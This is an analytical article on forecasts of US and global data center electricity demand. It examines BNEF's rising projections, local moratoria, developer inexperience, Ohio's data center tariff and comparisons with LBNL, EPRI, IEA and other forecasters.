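A data center project with a power supply still needs permission to build, which became harder to get in the summer of 2026. In mid-July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, enacted the first statewide moratorium on data centers, giving regulators up to a year to write rules that protect ratepayers, the environment and the grid. Latitude Media reported that legislatures in 15 states had considered temporary bans by then, and that nearly half of those attempts had failed.

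By August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott had announced a pause in data center approvals, according to Day and Chediak. Texas is the second-largest market in BNEF's forecast and has more than a third of the on-site gas projects BNEF tracks, so a long pause there would reduce both demand and supply in the sums above.

Higher bills are one cause of the opposition. PJM's independent market monitor has attributed a 75.5% increase in the region's power costs to data centers, according to Tom's Hardware. On-site gas doesn't fully avoid higher bills, because it raises demand for the fuel that about 60% of American households use for heating and cooking. It also brings noise and air pollution close to people's homes. In Memphis, the NAACP and its allies are suing over turbines that they say xAI runs without the required permits, as Krawczyk reported. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI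 data centers* (2026) identifies local backlash and reliability as threats to the off-grid approach.

The chip scenario leaves out local opposition because it assumes that only the supply of chips limits construction. The base model accounts for opposition only through historic build rates, which reflect the projects it stopped in the past but can't reflect measures as recent as those in New York and Texas.

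A local ban may move a data center instead of stopping it, so the national total could fall by much less than if every blocked project were canceled. But at BNEF's average pace, a non-hyperscale developer that lost its site in November 2026 and started again elsewhere would not open its data center until about April 2035. One more year of delay would push the project out of the 2035 forecast.

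## Why did the analysts say forecasting is getting harder?

A year before the July 2026 forecasts, BNEF's analysts considered a 1 GW data center large. By July 2026 their pipeline held more than 70 projects of that size, and a few were much larger, up to 10 GW. Nathalie Limandibhratha told the July briefing that these projects were "really skewing the project pipeline", Utility Dive reported. The analysts said they were also uncertain about how much power will be available and how much more efficient developers will become at building.

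Power and efficiency mainly affect when a data center opens. BNEF's full report describes on-site gas and local opposition as having opposite effects on development times, according to Axios' *Future of Energy* (2026). Nobody knows yet which effect will be stronger.

The 2035 forecast is sensitive to both. Non-hyperscalers account for about 11 GW a year of the growth, so if they all finished their projects a year sooner or later, the total would rise or fall by roughly that much.

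Even well-funded projects can face longer delays than that. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) describe a campus in New Mexico where Oracle said in June that it would deliver capacity in the first half of 2027. They expect no power there until 2029. The delay comes from the plan to generate power from gas on the site, which is supposed to avoid waiting for a slow grid. The project first planned to use gas turbines, but it ran into air pollution limits and switched to fuel cells in April. The fuel cells also need gas, and the pipeline lost its route when the state refused to let it cross state land.

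### Fewer, larger projects

When BNEF published its December 2025 outlook, only 10% of existing US data centers exceeded 50 megawatts (MW), while most of those in development were above 100 MW, according to Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025). A forecast based on a few big projects is less reliable than one based on many small ones, even if the total capacity and each project's odds of being built are the same.

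Suppose one pipeline contains 100 projects of 100 MW and another contains 10 projects of 1 GW. Both add up to 10 GW. Every project has a 50% chance of opening by the forecast year, and one project's success has no bearing on another's. The best forecast for either pipeline is 5 GW. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the result typically lands from the forecast, is:

standard deviation = project size × √(number of projects × chance of completion × chance of failure)

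100 small projects: 0.1 GW × √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 GW

10 large projects: 1 GW × √(10 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.6 GW

The table adds a third pipeline that consists of a single 10 GW project. The ranges for the first two pipelines cover at least 96% of outcomes:

| Pipeline | Forecast | Standard deviation | Likely range | Chance of 3 GW or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 projects of 100 MW | 5 GW | 0.5 GW | 4 to 6 GW | About 1 in 25,000 |
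| 10 projects of 1 GW | 5 GW | 1.6 GW | 2 to 8 GW | 17% |
| 1 project of 10 GW | 5 GW | 5 GW | 0 or 10 GW | 50% |

BNEF's national forecast covers far more than ten large projects, so much of this randomness averages out. With 70 projects of 1 GW and the same odds, the standard deviation is about 4 GW, which is small compared with the 147 GW the forecast adds by 2035. The randomness is a much bigger problem for a single utility or state, where one or two campuses may make up most of the growth.

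The national forecast is less safe than the 4 GW suggests, because the projects aren't independent. They need the same turbines and transformers, borrow from the same lenders and often hope to rent to the same few AI companies. To allow for this, the number under the square root has to be multiplied by:

1 + (number of projects − 1) × correlation

A correlation of 0 means projects succeed or fail independently, and 1 means they all succeed or fail together. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation for the 70 large projects from 4 GW to 12 GW. It also removes most of the advantage of small projects. In the first example, the standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 1.7 GW for the 100 small projects, and from 1.6 to 2.2 GW for the 10 large ones. Larger projects therefore make the forecast harder, but a shared shock, such as a fall in demand for AI, could cause a larger error than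 chance failures at individual sites.

Utilities also find demand harder to forecast. American Electric Power (AEP), which serves customers in 11 states, told PJM's forecasters that data centers had made load growth more concentrated and less tied to the underlying economy. AEP's *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025) concludes that this makes growth "more unpredictable using traditional modeling techniques".

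### When a 10 GW project runs late

If BNEF's 2030 forecast of 118 GW included a 10 GW data center opening all at once that year, and the opening slipped to 2032, the 2030 total would drop to 108 GW. Growth since 2025 would fall from 71 GW to 61 GW, or by 14%. It would take delays at 100 data centers of 100 MW each to have the same effect.

A real campus of that size would open in stages. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, plans one at a former uranium enrichment plant near Piketon, Ohio. The first 800 MW should be available in 2028, and construction continues through 2032, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026). This table assumes that the campus reaches 10 GW and that the remaining 9.2 GW opens in four equal yearly steps:

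| End of year | On schedule | Two years late | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.8 GW | 0 | 0.8 GW |
| 2030 | 5.4 GW | 0.8 GW | 4.6 GW |
| 2032 | 10 GW | 5.4 GW | 4.6 GW |
| 2034 | 10 GW | 10 GW | 0 |

The delay lowers the 2030 forecast by 4.6 GW, or about 4%, but doesn't change the 2035 forecast. One project's schedule can therefore make a forecast for a single year wrong by several gigawatts, even when the forecaster is right that the project will go ahead.

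The schedule at Piketon could easily change. The later phases need new power plants, a transmission line of roughly 50 miles, permits and financing. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM plans to study SoftBank's Ohio AI project under state agreement approach* that PJM had not yet studied the campus in October, when it filed its study plans with regulators. The local utility, AEP Ohio (2026), expects power to start flowing to the site in 2029, a year after the developer's date for the first phase. The two dates may be compatible, because OpenAI, the future tenant, says the first phase can mostly use existing electrical equipment.

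OpenAI has agreed to lease about 8 GW of computing capacity there for 20 years. The chipmaker Nvidia has given guarantees for the first 4.25 GW, and could owe up to $105 billion if OpenAI failed to pay. The guarantees make the project easier to finance, but the 8 GW still depends on the fortunes of one company.

Howland (2026) reports in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* that AEP's contracted large loads jumped 22% to 84 GW in October. SB Energy's campus accounts for 10.4 GW of the increase of about 15 GW. Anyone keeping a list of projects has to decide whether to enter the campus as 8 GW of computing capacity or 10.4 GW of contracted load.

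### Developers without a record

For the July outlook, BloombergNEF examined the 150 largest data center projects announced in the US. Of the top 100, 52 came from companies that had never built one. Those 52 projects total 87 GW, an average of 1.7 GW each. BloombergNEF says this inexperience increases "execution risk", the danger that a developer won't deliver a project as planned, though it may not lead to cancellations.

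BNEF also measures how far projects exceed their developers' experience. Its scaling factor is the size of a project divided by the size of the largest one its developer has delivered. For the 100 largest projects, the median rose from 2.1 in early 2015 to 8.7 in late 2025. At a factor of 8.7, a developer whose largest delivered data center is 100 MW would be planning one of 870 MW.

The factor can't be calculated for a company that has delivered nothing, because that would mean dividing by zero. The median of 8.7 therefore probably covers only developers with some experience. If so, the two findings are separate problems. About half of the largest projects belong to first-time developers, and most of the others are far bigger than anything their developers have finished.

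Building a data center today takes expertise in financing, land, power and customer contracts, and Latitude Media describes that expertise as hard to fake. BNEF's Mark Daly said that estimates of how quickly developers overcome local opposition are based on the record of experienced companies, according to Heatmap's *Data Centers Will Use Enough Electricity to Power Every U.S. Household*. He expects more delays as beginners take on more of the planned projects.

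A change in who is building can make a historic completion rate wrong even if nobody gets worse at it. Take some invented rates. Experienced developers finish 80% of their capacity and beginners finish 30%. If beginners used to have a fifth of the pipeline, the overall rate was:

0.80 × 80% + 0.20 × 30% = 70%

If beginners now have 52%, it becomes:

0.48 × 80% + 0.52 × 30% = 54%

A forecaster who kept using a 70% completion rate would overestimate completions by almost a third. Separate rates for each type of developer would solve this, and BNEF may use them, since it now splits its forecast that way. For the 87 GW from first-time builders, each ten-percentage-point change in the completion rate changes the forecast by nearly 9 GW.

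But estimating a separate rate for each group of projects requires a record of past projects in that group. If the true rate is 50%, an estimate based on 100 past projects has a standard error of 5 percentage points, while one based on 10 has a standard error of 16 points. When BNEF published its December outlook, the first few gigawatt-scale sites were just starting to open or still a few years from opening, so there is almost no record from which to calculate a rate for beginners building at that scale.

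Beginners also differ a lot from one another. DataOne had never built a data center in the US when it promised to finish the first 50 MW of a New Jersey site in four months. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that it took 10 or 11 months, which is still very fast for the industry. Another newcomer, Energy Abundance, announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no physical progress. A forecaster who assumed that both companies would build at the average beginner's pace would be wrong about each.

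BNEF says execution risk has historically fallen once construction begins, which would make DataOne the safer choice once it broke ground. But BNEF is watching some markets, including West Texas, where that risk may be rising.

### BNEF's forecasts so far

In 15 months, BNEF raised its 2035 forecast from 78 GW to 106 GW and then to 194 GW, 2.5 times the original figure.

A forecast should change with the news, but the direction of the next change should be hard to predict. If forecasters can already tell that the news will push their number up, they should raise it now. Two increases in a row are weak evidence of a predictable pattern, since that would happen a quarter of the time if increases and decreases were equally likely. These two are more telling because both followed a surge in announcements. Marshall (2025), in *Data center boom may need 36% more power than previously thought*,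 reported that the December update reflected more than 140 projects announced over the previous few months.

Kou and Limandibhratha called BNEF's April 2025 forecast "relatively conservative." They explained that they were allowing for the difficulty of securing land, power and permits and of building the data centers, and that they weren't skeptical about the market for AI. Those difficulties remain, and local opposition has grown since, so easier construction can't explain the higher forecast.

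So far, BNEF's forecast can be compared with actual capacity only for the end of 2025, when 47 GW was installed, 16% more than forecast. Almost every region had more capacity than BNEF expected. The largest miss was in Texas, where the ERCOT region had an estimated 8.9 GW, 20% more than the forecast of 7.4 GW. That 1.5 GW difference was only about a quarter of the national error of about 6 GW.

This is a big error for a forecast of the near future, and some of the capacity that BNEF missed had probably opened before 2025. Growing from BNEF's earlier figure of 34 GW at the end of 2024 to 47 GW would take 13 GW of new data centers in a year. That is well above the grid's record of 10 GW, and very few sites had their own gas plants.

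Other firms' counts of recent construction don't settle the matter. The research firm Sightline Climate counted nearly 6 GW coming online in 2025, less than half of the 13 GW, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). But SemiAnalysis criticized Sightline's tracker for leaving out many sites. BNEF wasn't alone in being surprised by 2025. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) reported that demand had outpaced even some of the most bullish forecasts.

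The 2025 error doesn't mean the 2035 forecast is also too low. Data centers that opened in 2025 had usually been in development for years, and few were close to a gigawatt. Much of the capacity due by 2035 is in early-stage projects, where inexperience and a lack of power supply matter more.

Forecasting the next year or so may not have become harder. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who check sites against satellite images and local filings, say SemiAnalysis's forecast for the end of 2026 changed over six months by only about 1% for data centers that hyperscalers build for themselves in North America and by less than 5% for colocation. A stable forecast can still be wrong, and SemiAnalysis sells this one. But SemiAnalysis's explanation for the stability is plausible. It says most delays and cancellations hit speculative projects that it had never expected to open before 2028.

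### Requests that never become data centers

The speculative projects are also the basis of the argument that forecasts are too high. Knuhtsen and colleagues put requests for large grid connections in the US at over 1,000 GW, up from a little over 500 GW in December 2025. ERCOT alone was assessing more than 410 GW in April, nearly five times its grid's record demand. They consider 311 GW of that to be "phantom" demand.

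Some requests for power are duplicates. A developer who asks three utilities to supply the same 1 GW data center adds 3 GW to the total. Other requests come from landowners and developers who lack financing or a customer and hope a place in the queue will attract one.

Ohio has tested how many requests remain when developers have to commit money. In July 2025 the state's utility regulator, PUCO (2025), ordered AEP Ohio to create a separate tariff for data centers. The tariff applies to sites above 25 MW, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further*. Developers have to pay for a study of their request and then sign a 12-year contract with minimum charges, which they owe whether or not they use the power. If they leave early, they owe three years of payments. Those without strong credit must also put up collateral equal to half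 the minimum charges.

The requests fell at each step:

| Step | Data center load | Share of original requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests before the tariff | More than 30 GW | 100% |
| Developers paid for a study | 13.0 GW | 43% |
| Developers signed contracts | 5.6 GW | 19% |

AEP Ohio had reported the drop to 5.6 GW months before BloombergNEF cited the 13 GW figure in its November study. Zach Miller, who manages data center connections at the utility, said the rules separate real projects from "tire kickers" (Tomich, 2026, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*).

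The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members worry about paying for unneeded power lines, says the drop proves nothing about forecasts. Its president, Ryan Augsburger, said AEP had quoted the 30 GW figure to the media but "never used" it as a load forecast for planning, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026).

AEP's slides for PJM support him on that point, but they also contain a forecast that was too high. In September 2025, AEP counted 85% of the 13.0 GW of paid study requests, to match a provision of the tariff, and included the resulting 11.1 GW in its projections for the 2030s. Five months later, developers had signed for about half of that. Paying for a study was a much weaker sign of commitment than AEP had assumed. New Project Media reports that AEP will now use the lower figure for PJM's transmission planning.

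Ohio's 19% doesn't apply to BNEF's whole pipeline, which includes projects already under construction. AEP Ohio had signed contracts for another 12.2 GW of data centers before the tariff took effect. If the 30 GW of requests didn't include those, developers had asked for about 42 GW in all and had contracts for almost 18 GW, or 42%. That is roughly in line with BNEF's base model, in which between a third and a half of the pipeline seems to open by 2035. The share that opens in Ohio could still be lower than 42%, because a developer with a signed contract may not finish the data center.

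Some of the demand that left Ohio's queue may have gone to other states. AEP's contracted load across all its territories doubled to 56 GW between the fall of 2025 and February 2026, with about 36 GW of it in Texas, according to T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast* (2026). Contracts are better evidence of demand than requests in a queue. In October, SB Energy's campus added 10.4 GW to AEP's contracts in Ohio, nearly twice the combined load of the data centers that signed up in the tariff's first round.

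## How do BNEF's figures compare with other forecasts?

Utility Dive reported that BNEF's analysts called their base outlook relatively conservative and said it is in the middle of outside estimates. According to Nathalie Limandibhratha, those estimates of installed capacity in 2030 span about 100 GW. BNEF hasn't published a list of the estimates, but enough other forecasts are public to check the claim.

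This table shows forecasts for the US in their original units. Utility Dive reported the S&P and Bank of America figures, and Smith and colleagues compare their own estimate for LBNL with those of EPRI and the IEA:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Figure | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNEF, base model | July 2026 | 118 GW of installed capacity in 2030 | Counts projects |
| LBNL | June 2026 | 649 TWh in 2030 (range 521–843) | Counts equipment shipments |
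| EPRI | 2026 | About 390–800 TWh in 2030 | Counts projects by state |
| S&P | 2026 | More than 180 GW of demand in 2030 | Not reported |
| Bank of America | 2026 | About 125 GW of added load in five years | Not reported |
| Grid Strategies | Late 2025 | About 65 GW of added load by 2030 | Market analysis |
| IEA | April 2025 | About 430 TWh in 2030 | Similar to LBNL's |

Comparing the raw numbers can be misleading. For example, Bank of America's 125 GW counts only growth, so it is comparable to the 71 GW of growth in BNEF's base model, not the 118 GW total.

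### How 118 GW and 148 GW can both be right

LBNL expects data centers to use 11.8% of US electricity in 2030. BNEF expects around 12%, according to Tom's Hardware's *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW* (2026). But LBNL forecasts 148 GW of capacity, a quarter more than BNEF does.

The difference is mostly one of units. LBNL's 148 GW is the grid connection capacity that data centers request from utilities. Smith and colleagues assume that data centers use half of it on average:

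649 TWh ÷ 8.76 = 74 GW of average draw

74 GW ÷ 0.50 = 148 GW of requested capacity

BNEF's 118 GW is installed capacity. It would consume the same electricity at this utilization:

74 GW ÷ 118 GW = 63%

In December 2025, BNEF used a rate of 59% for the present and 69% for 2035. The midpoint is 64%, so 63% is about the rate one would expect for 2030. The two forecasts are consistent if developers request about 1.25 GW of grid connection for every gigawatt they install and keep the extra 0.25 GW as a reserve.

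When LBNL's growth rate is also converted to installed capacity, it is about 14 GW a year between 2024 and 2030, the same as in BNEF's base model. LBNL's requested capacity grows faster, by 17.4 GW a year.

LBNL's 50% rate is a rough estimate. At 60%, the 649 TWh would need only 123 GW of connections. Smith and colleagues say the industry is trying to raise the rate through better power system design and demand management.

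### Why similar percentages can hide different forecasts

The matching 12% shares are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because each forecaster divides by its own estimate of total US electricity use. LBNL takes its total, about 5,500 TWh, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Smith and colleagues calculate that reaching that total would require electricity use outside data centers to grow 24% from 2024 to 2030.

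BNEF's published shares imply a national total of about 4,100 TWh today and 5,900 TWh in 2035. If the total grows steadily, it will be about 5,000 TWh in 2030, and data centers' 12% share would be about 600 TWh. BNEF's 118 GW would then run at 58% utilization instead of 63%, and BNEF's forecast would be about 8% below LBNL's in terawatt-hours.

EPRI's range of 9% to 17% corresponds to an even lower national total, between 4,300 and 4,700 TWh. LBNL's 649 TWh would be 14% of 4,700 TWh. A forecast percentage can therefore be higher simply because the forecaster expects less growth in the rest of the economy.

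### A chip-based forecast that matches the base model

LBNL's method is much closer to BNEF's AI chip scenario than to its base model. Smith and colleagues start from equipment shipments and don't model changes in supply chains, regulation or the availability of grid power. Yet their result for 2030 matches BNEF's base forecast, which estimates what developers will build.

Taken at face value, this means the data centers in BNEF's base model could power all the chips LBNL expects to be running in 2030, so there would be no 42 GW gap that year.

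The forecasts probably contradict each other mainly because the models allow different amounts of power per chip. LBNL uses average draw and assumes that inference servers do little computing for much of the day. Adding up rated power for the same shipments, as in the earlier check of BNEF's 207 GW, gives roughly 150 GW in 2030 for AI servers alone. Whether BNEF's gap appears by 2030 therefore depends partly on how developers size their buildings. If they plan for every server to draw its maximum power at once, they will run out of capacity much sooner than if they plan for measured peaks.

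### Whether BNEF is in the middle

The next table converts every forecast to both units. It uses the 64% utilization that BNEF's December rates suggest for 2030, and it adds the growth forecasts from Bank of America and Grid Strategies to the 47 GW installed at the end of 2025:

| Forecast | Installed capacity in 2030 | Electricity use in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, April 2025 | 77 GW | 430 TWh |
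| EPRI | 70–143 GW | 390–800 TWh |
| Grid Strategies | 112 GW | 630 TWh |
| LBNL | 116 GW (93–150) | 649 TWh (521–843) |
| BNEF, base model | 118 GW | 660 TWh |
| Bank of America | 172 GW | 960 TWh |
| S&P | More than 180 GW | More than 1,010 TWh |

The other forecasts support BNEF's claim. Its forecast is close to those of LBNL and Grid Strategies, and the IEA and S&P forecasts differ by just over 100 GW, in line with the range Limandibhratha gave. The midpoint between those two is about 129 GW, so it is also fair to call BNEF's forecast "relatively conservative".

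The two highest figures are the least certain, because Utility Dive calls them "demand" and "load" without saying how S&P and Bank of America define the terms. If S&P means installed capacity, its forecast would equal 18% of US electricity, even measured against NERC's high national total. It would also be well above the top of LBNL's range, which Smith and colleagues calculated by setting every assumption to its highest value at once.

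If S&P instead counts requested grid capacity, as LBNL does, 180 GW corresponds to about 790 TWh and 141 GW of installed capacity. That would put S&P's forecast within both LBNL's and EPRI's ranges, so this reading seems more likely. Treating Bank of America's figure the same way lowers its total to 145 GW. The forecasts would then run from 77 GW to 145 GW, and BNEF's would no longer be conservative, since it would be slightly above the midpoint.

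Bank of America's five-year period may also end in 2031 instead of 2030. At a constant growth rate, BNEF's base model would reach about 130 GW by the end of 2031, which would narrow the difference a little more.

BNEF's forecasts moved to the middle of the range only recently. When BNEF published its December 2025 outlook, Marshall wrote that it tended to forecast less growth than the federal government and other analysts. Axios called BNEF's forecast for 2035 conservative compared with those of Goldman Sachs, Boston Consulting Group and McKinsey, even after BNEF had raised it.

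Other forecasters have also raised their estimates. EPRI's forecast has more than doubled since 2024, and S&P's rose by over a third between October 2025 and April 2026, as 钟 (2026) reported in *数据中心用电量预计2035年翻四倍*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT168. If S&P's April forecast is the one above 180 GW, its October forecast was about 135 GW. BNEF's position in the middle is weak evidence that it is right, because these firms see many of the same announcements, and a fall in demand for AI would make most of them wrong in the same direction.

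LBNL's forecast has moved less. Its new estimate for 2028, 464 TWh, falls in the middle of the range it published in December 2024. Method may explain part of this. A developer can announce a campus years before anyone orders chips for it, so a surge of announcements raises the number of projects counted before it raises the number of chips shipped. LBNL's stability was also partly luck, because the number of chips in its data fell while the power of each chip rose.

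According to Smith and colleagues, estimates from EPRI, Goldman Sachs and Boston Consulting Group broadly agree that US data centers used 60 to 80 TWh around 2017 and 150 to 200 TWh by 2023. The forecasts for 2030 differ much more, by a factor of more than two.

### Why the IEA has barely changed its outlook

In April 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA) forecast that data centers worldwide would use about 945 TWh in 2030. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November 2026, raised that forecast to about 1,000 TWh, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). The IEA's forecast therefore rose by about 6% in 19 months, while BNEF's forecast of US demand in 2030 rose by more than 80% in 15 months.

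The IEA's new figure comes from its Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That scenario is based on governments' stated policies, so unlike BNEF's chip scenario, it isn't meant as an upper bound.

The IEA attributes its restrained forecast to bottlenecks, including shortages of advanced chips, other computing components, gas turbines and transformers. These make faster growth less likely in the near term, though growth could be higher after 2030, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

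The IEA has plenty of evidence that developers want to build. In its November outlook, it counted fewer than 100 large AI projects that would together need 50 GW, about as much as the UK's peak demand, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The IEA now monitors 93 AI data centers by satellite and found that capacity had grown tenfold in two years. In some of the main growth markets, the planned projects would need more power than the whole local grid supplies at its peak. The IEA treats this as a warning about the grid and hasn't raised its forecast to match the plans.

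BNEF knows about the same bottlenecks but handles them differently. It applies historic build rates to a list of projects, so another 101 GW of announcements raises the forecast unless BNEF also lowers the rates. It expects on-site gas to make up for slow grid connections, while the IEA lists gas turbines among the shortages. The gas plants already operating or under construction give some support to BNEF's expectation for 2030.

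Part of BNEF's increase also came from catching up with the IEA's forecast. With the utilization rates BNEF was using at the time, its April 2025 forecast for 2030 converts to about 310 TWh, well below the IEA's 430 TWh for the US. The December forecast converts to about 440 TWh, almost the same as the IEA's. Only the July forecast, at about 660 TWh, was far above the IEA's.

The IEA's US figure is also old. LBNL used a broadly similar method with newer data and arrived at 649 TWh, about 50% more. Much of the difference therefore comes from the age of the data rather than the method. Smith and colleagues see the gap as a sign of how sensitive these forecasts are to assumptions about chip and server shipments.

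Even with newer data, the IEA's US forecast would probably still be lower than LBNL's. If the US used 649 TWh of the IEA's 1,000 TWh world total in 2030, the rest of the world would use about 350 TWh. That is only about 40% more than the roughly 245 TWh it used in 2025, based on the IEA's world total and BNEF's US figures, while US use would nearly triple over the same five years. More likely, the IEA still expects less growth in the US than LBNL and BNEF do.

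Efficiency gains complicate all these forecasts. The IEA says the energy needed for each AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But people are giving AI more demanding work, such as running agents, and the IEA expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centers to triple by 2030 despite the efficiency gains.

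### World totals in 2033 and 2035

In November 2026, BNEF forecast that data centers worldwide would use 2,354 TWh in 2035, or 7% of all electricity. That is almost four times the present level, so present use must be about 600 TWh.

That starting point is higher than the IEA's. The IEA estimated 415 TWh for 2024, and 17% growth brought the total to about 485 TWh in 2025. Some of the difference may come from comparing different years. Tom's Hardware reported that the research firm Gartner expects 565 TWh in 2026, which is close to BNEF's level if "present" means 2026.

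BNEF and the IEA are closer on world growth than their US figures suggest. BNEF expects world data center power use to quadruple in ten years, which at a constant growth rate means doubling every five. The IEA also expects it to double by 2030. At that constant rate, BNEF's forecast would reach 1,100 to 1,200 TWh in 2030, compared with the IEA's 1,000 TWh. BNEF's actual 2030 figure may well be higher, because its US forecast grows faster in the first five years than in the next five.

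The AI chip scenario leads to a higher world total. If the 1,935 TWh of growth that IT之家 reported belongs to the scenario, as seems likely, the total is:

600 TWh + 1,935 TWh = 2,535 TWh in 2033

The chip scenario's figure for 2033 is only 8% higher than BNEF's November forecast for 2035, which was 2,354 TWh. The November forecast implies about 1,790 TWh in 2033 if use grows at a constant rate, or 2,000 TWh if it rises by the same amount each year. The chip scenario is 27% to 42% higher than these 2033 estimates.

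The gap shrinks if BNEF counts the 1,935 TWh from 2023, as it does the scenario's 325 GW. The 1,935 TWh would then come on top of world use in 2022, which was about 330 TWh if use grew 12% a year to reach the IEA's figure for 2024. That would make the 2033 total about 2,265 TWh, or 13% to 26% above the November forecast. But the 325 GW covers only AI servers. If the 1,935 TWh does too, any growth in ordinary computing would add to the total and widen the gap again.
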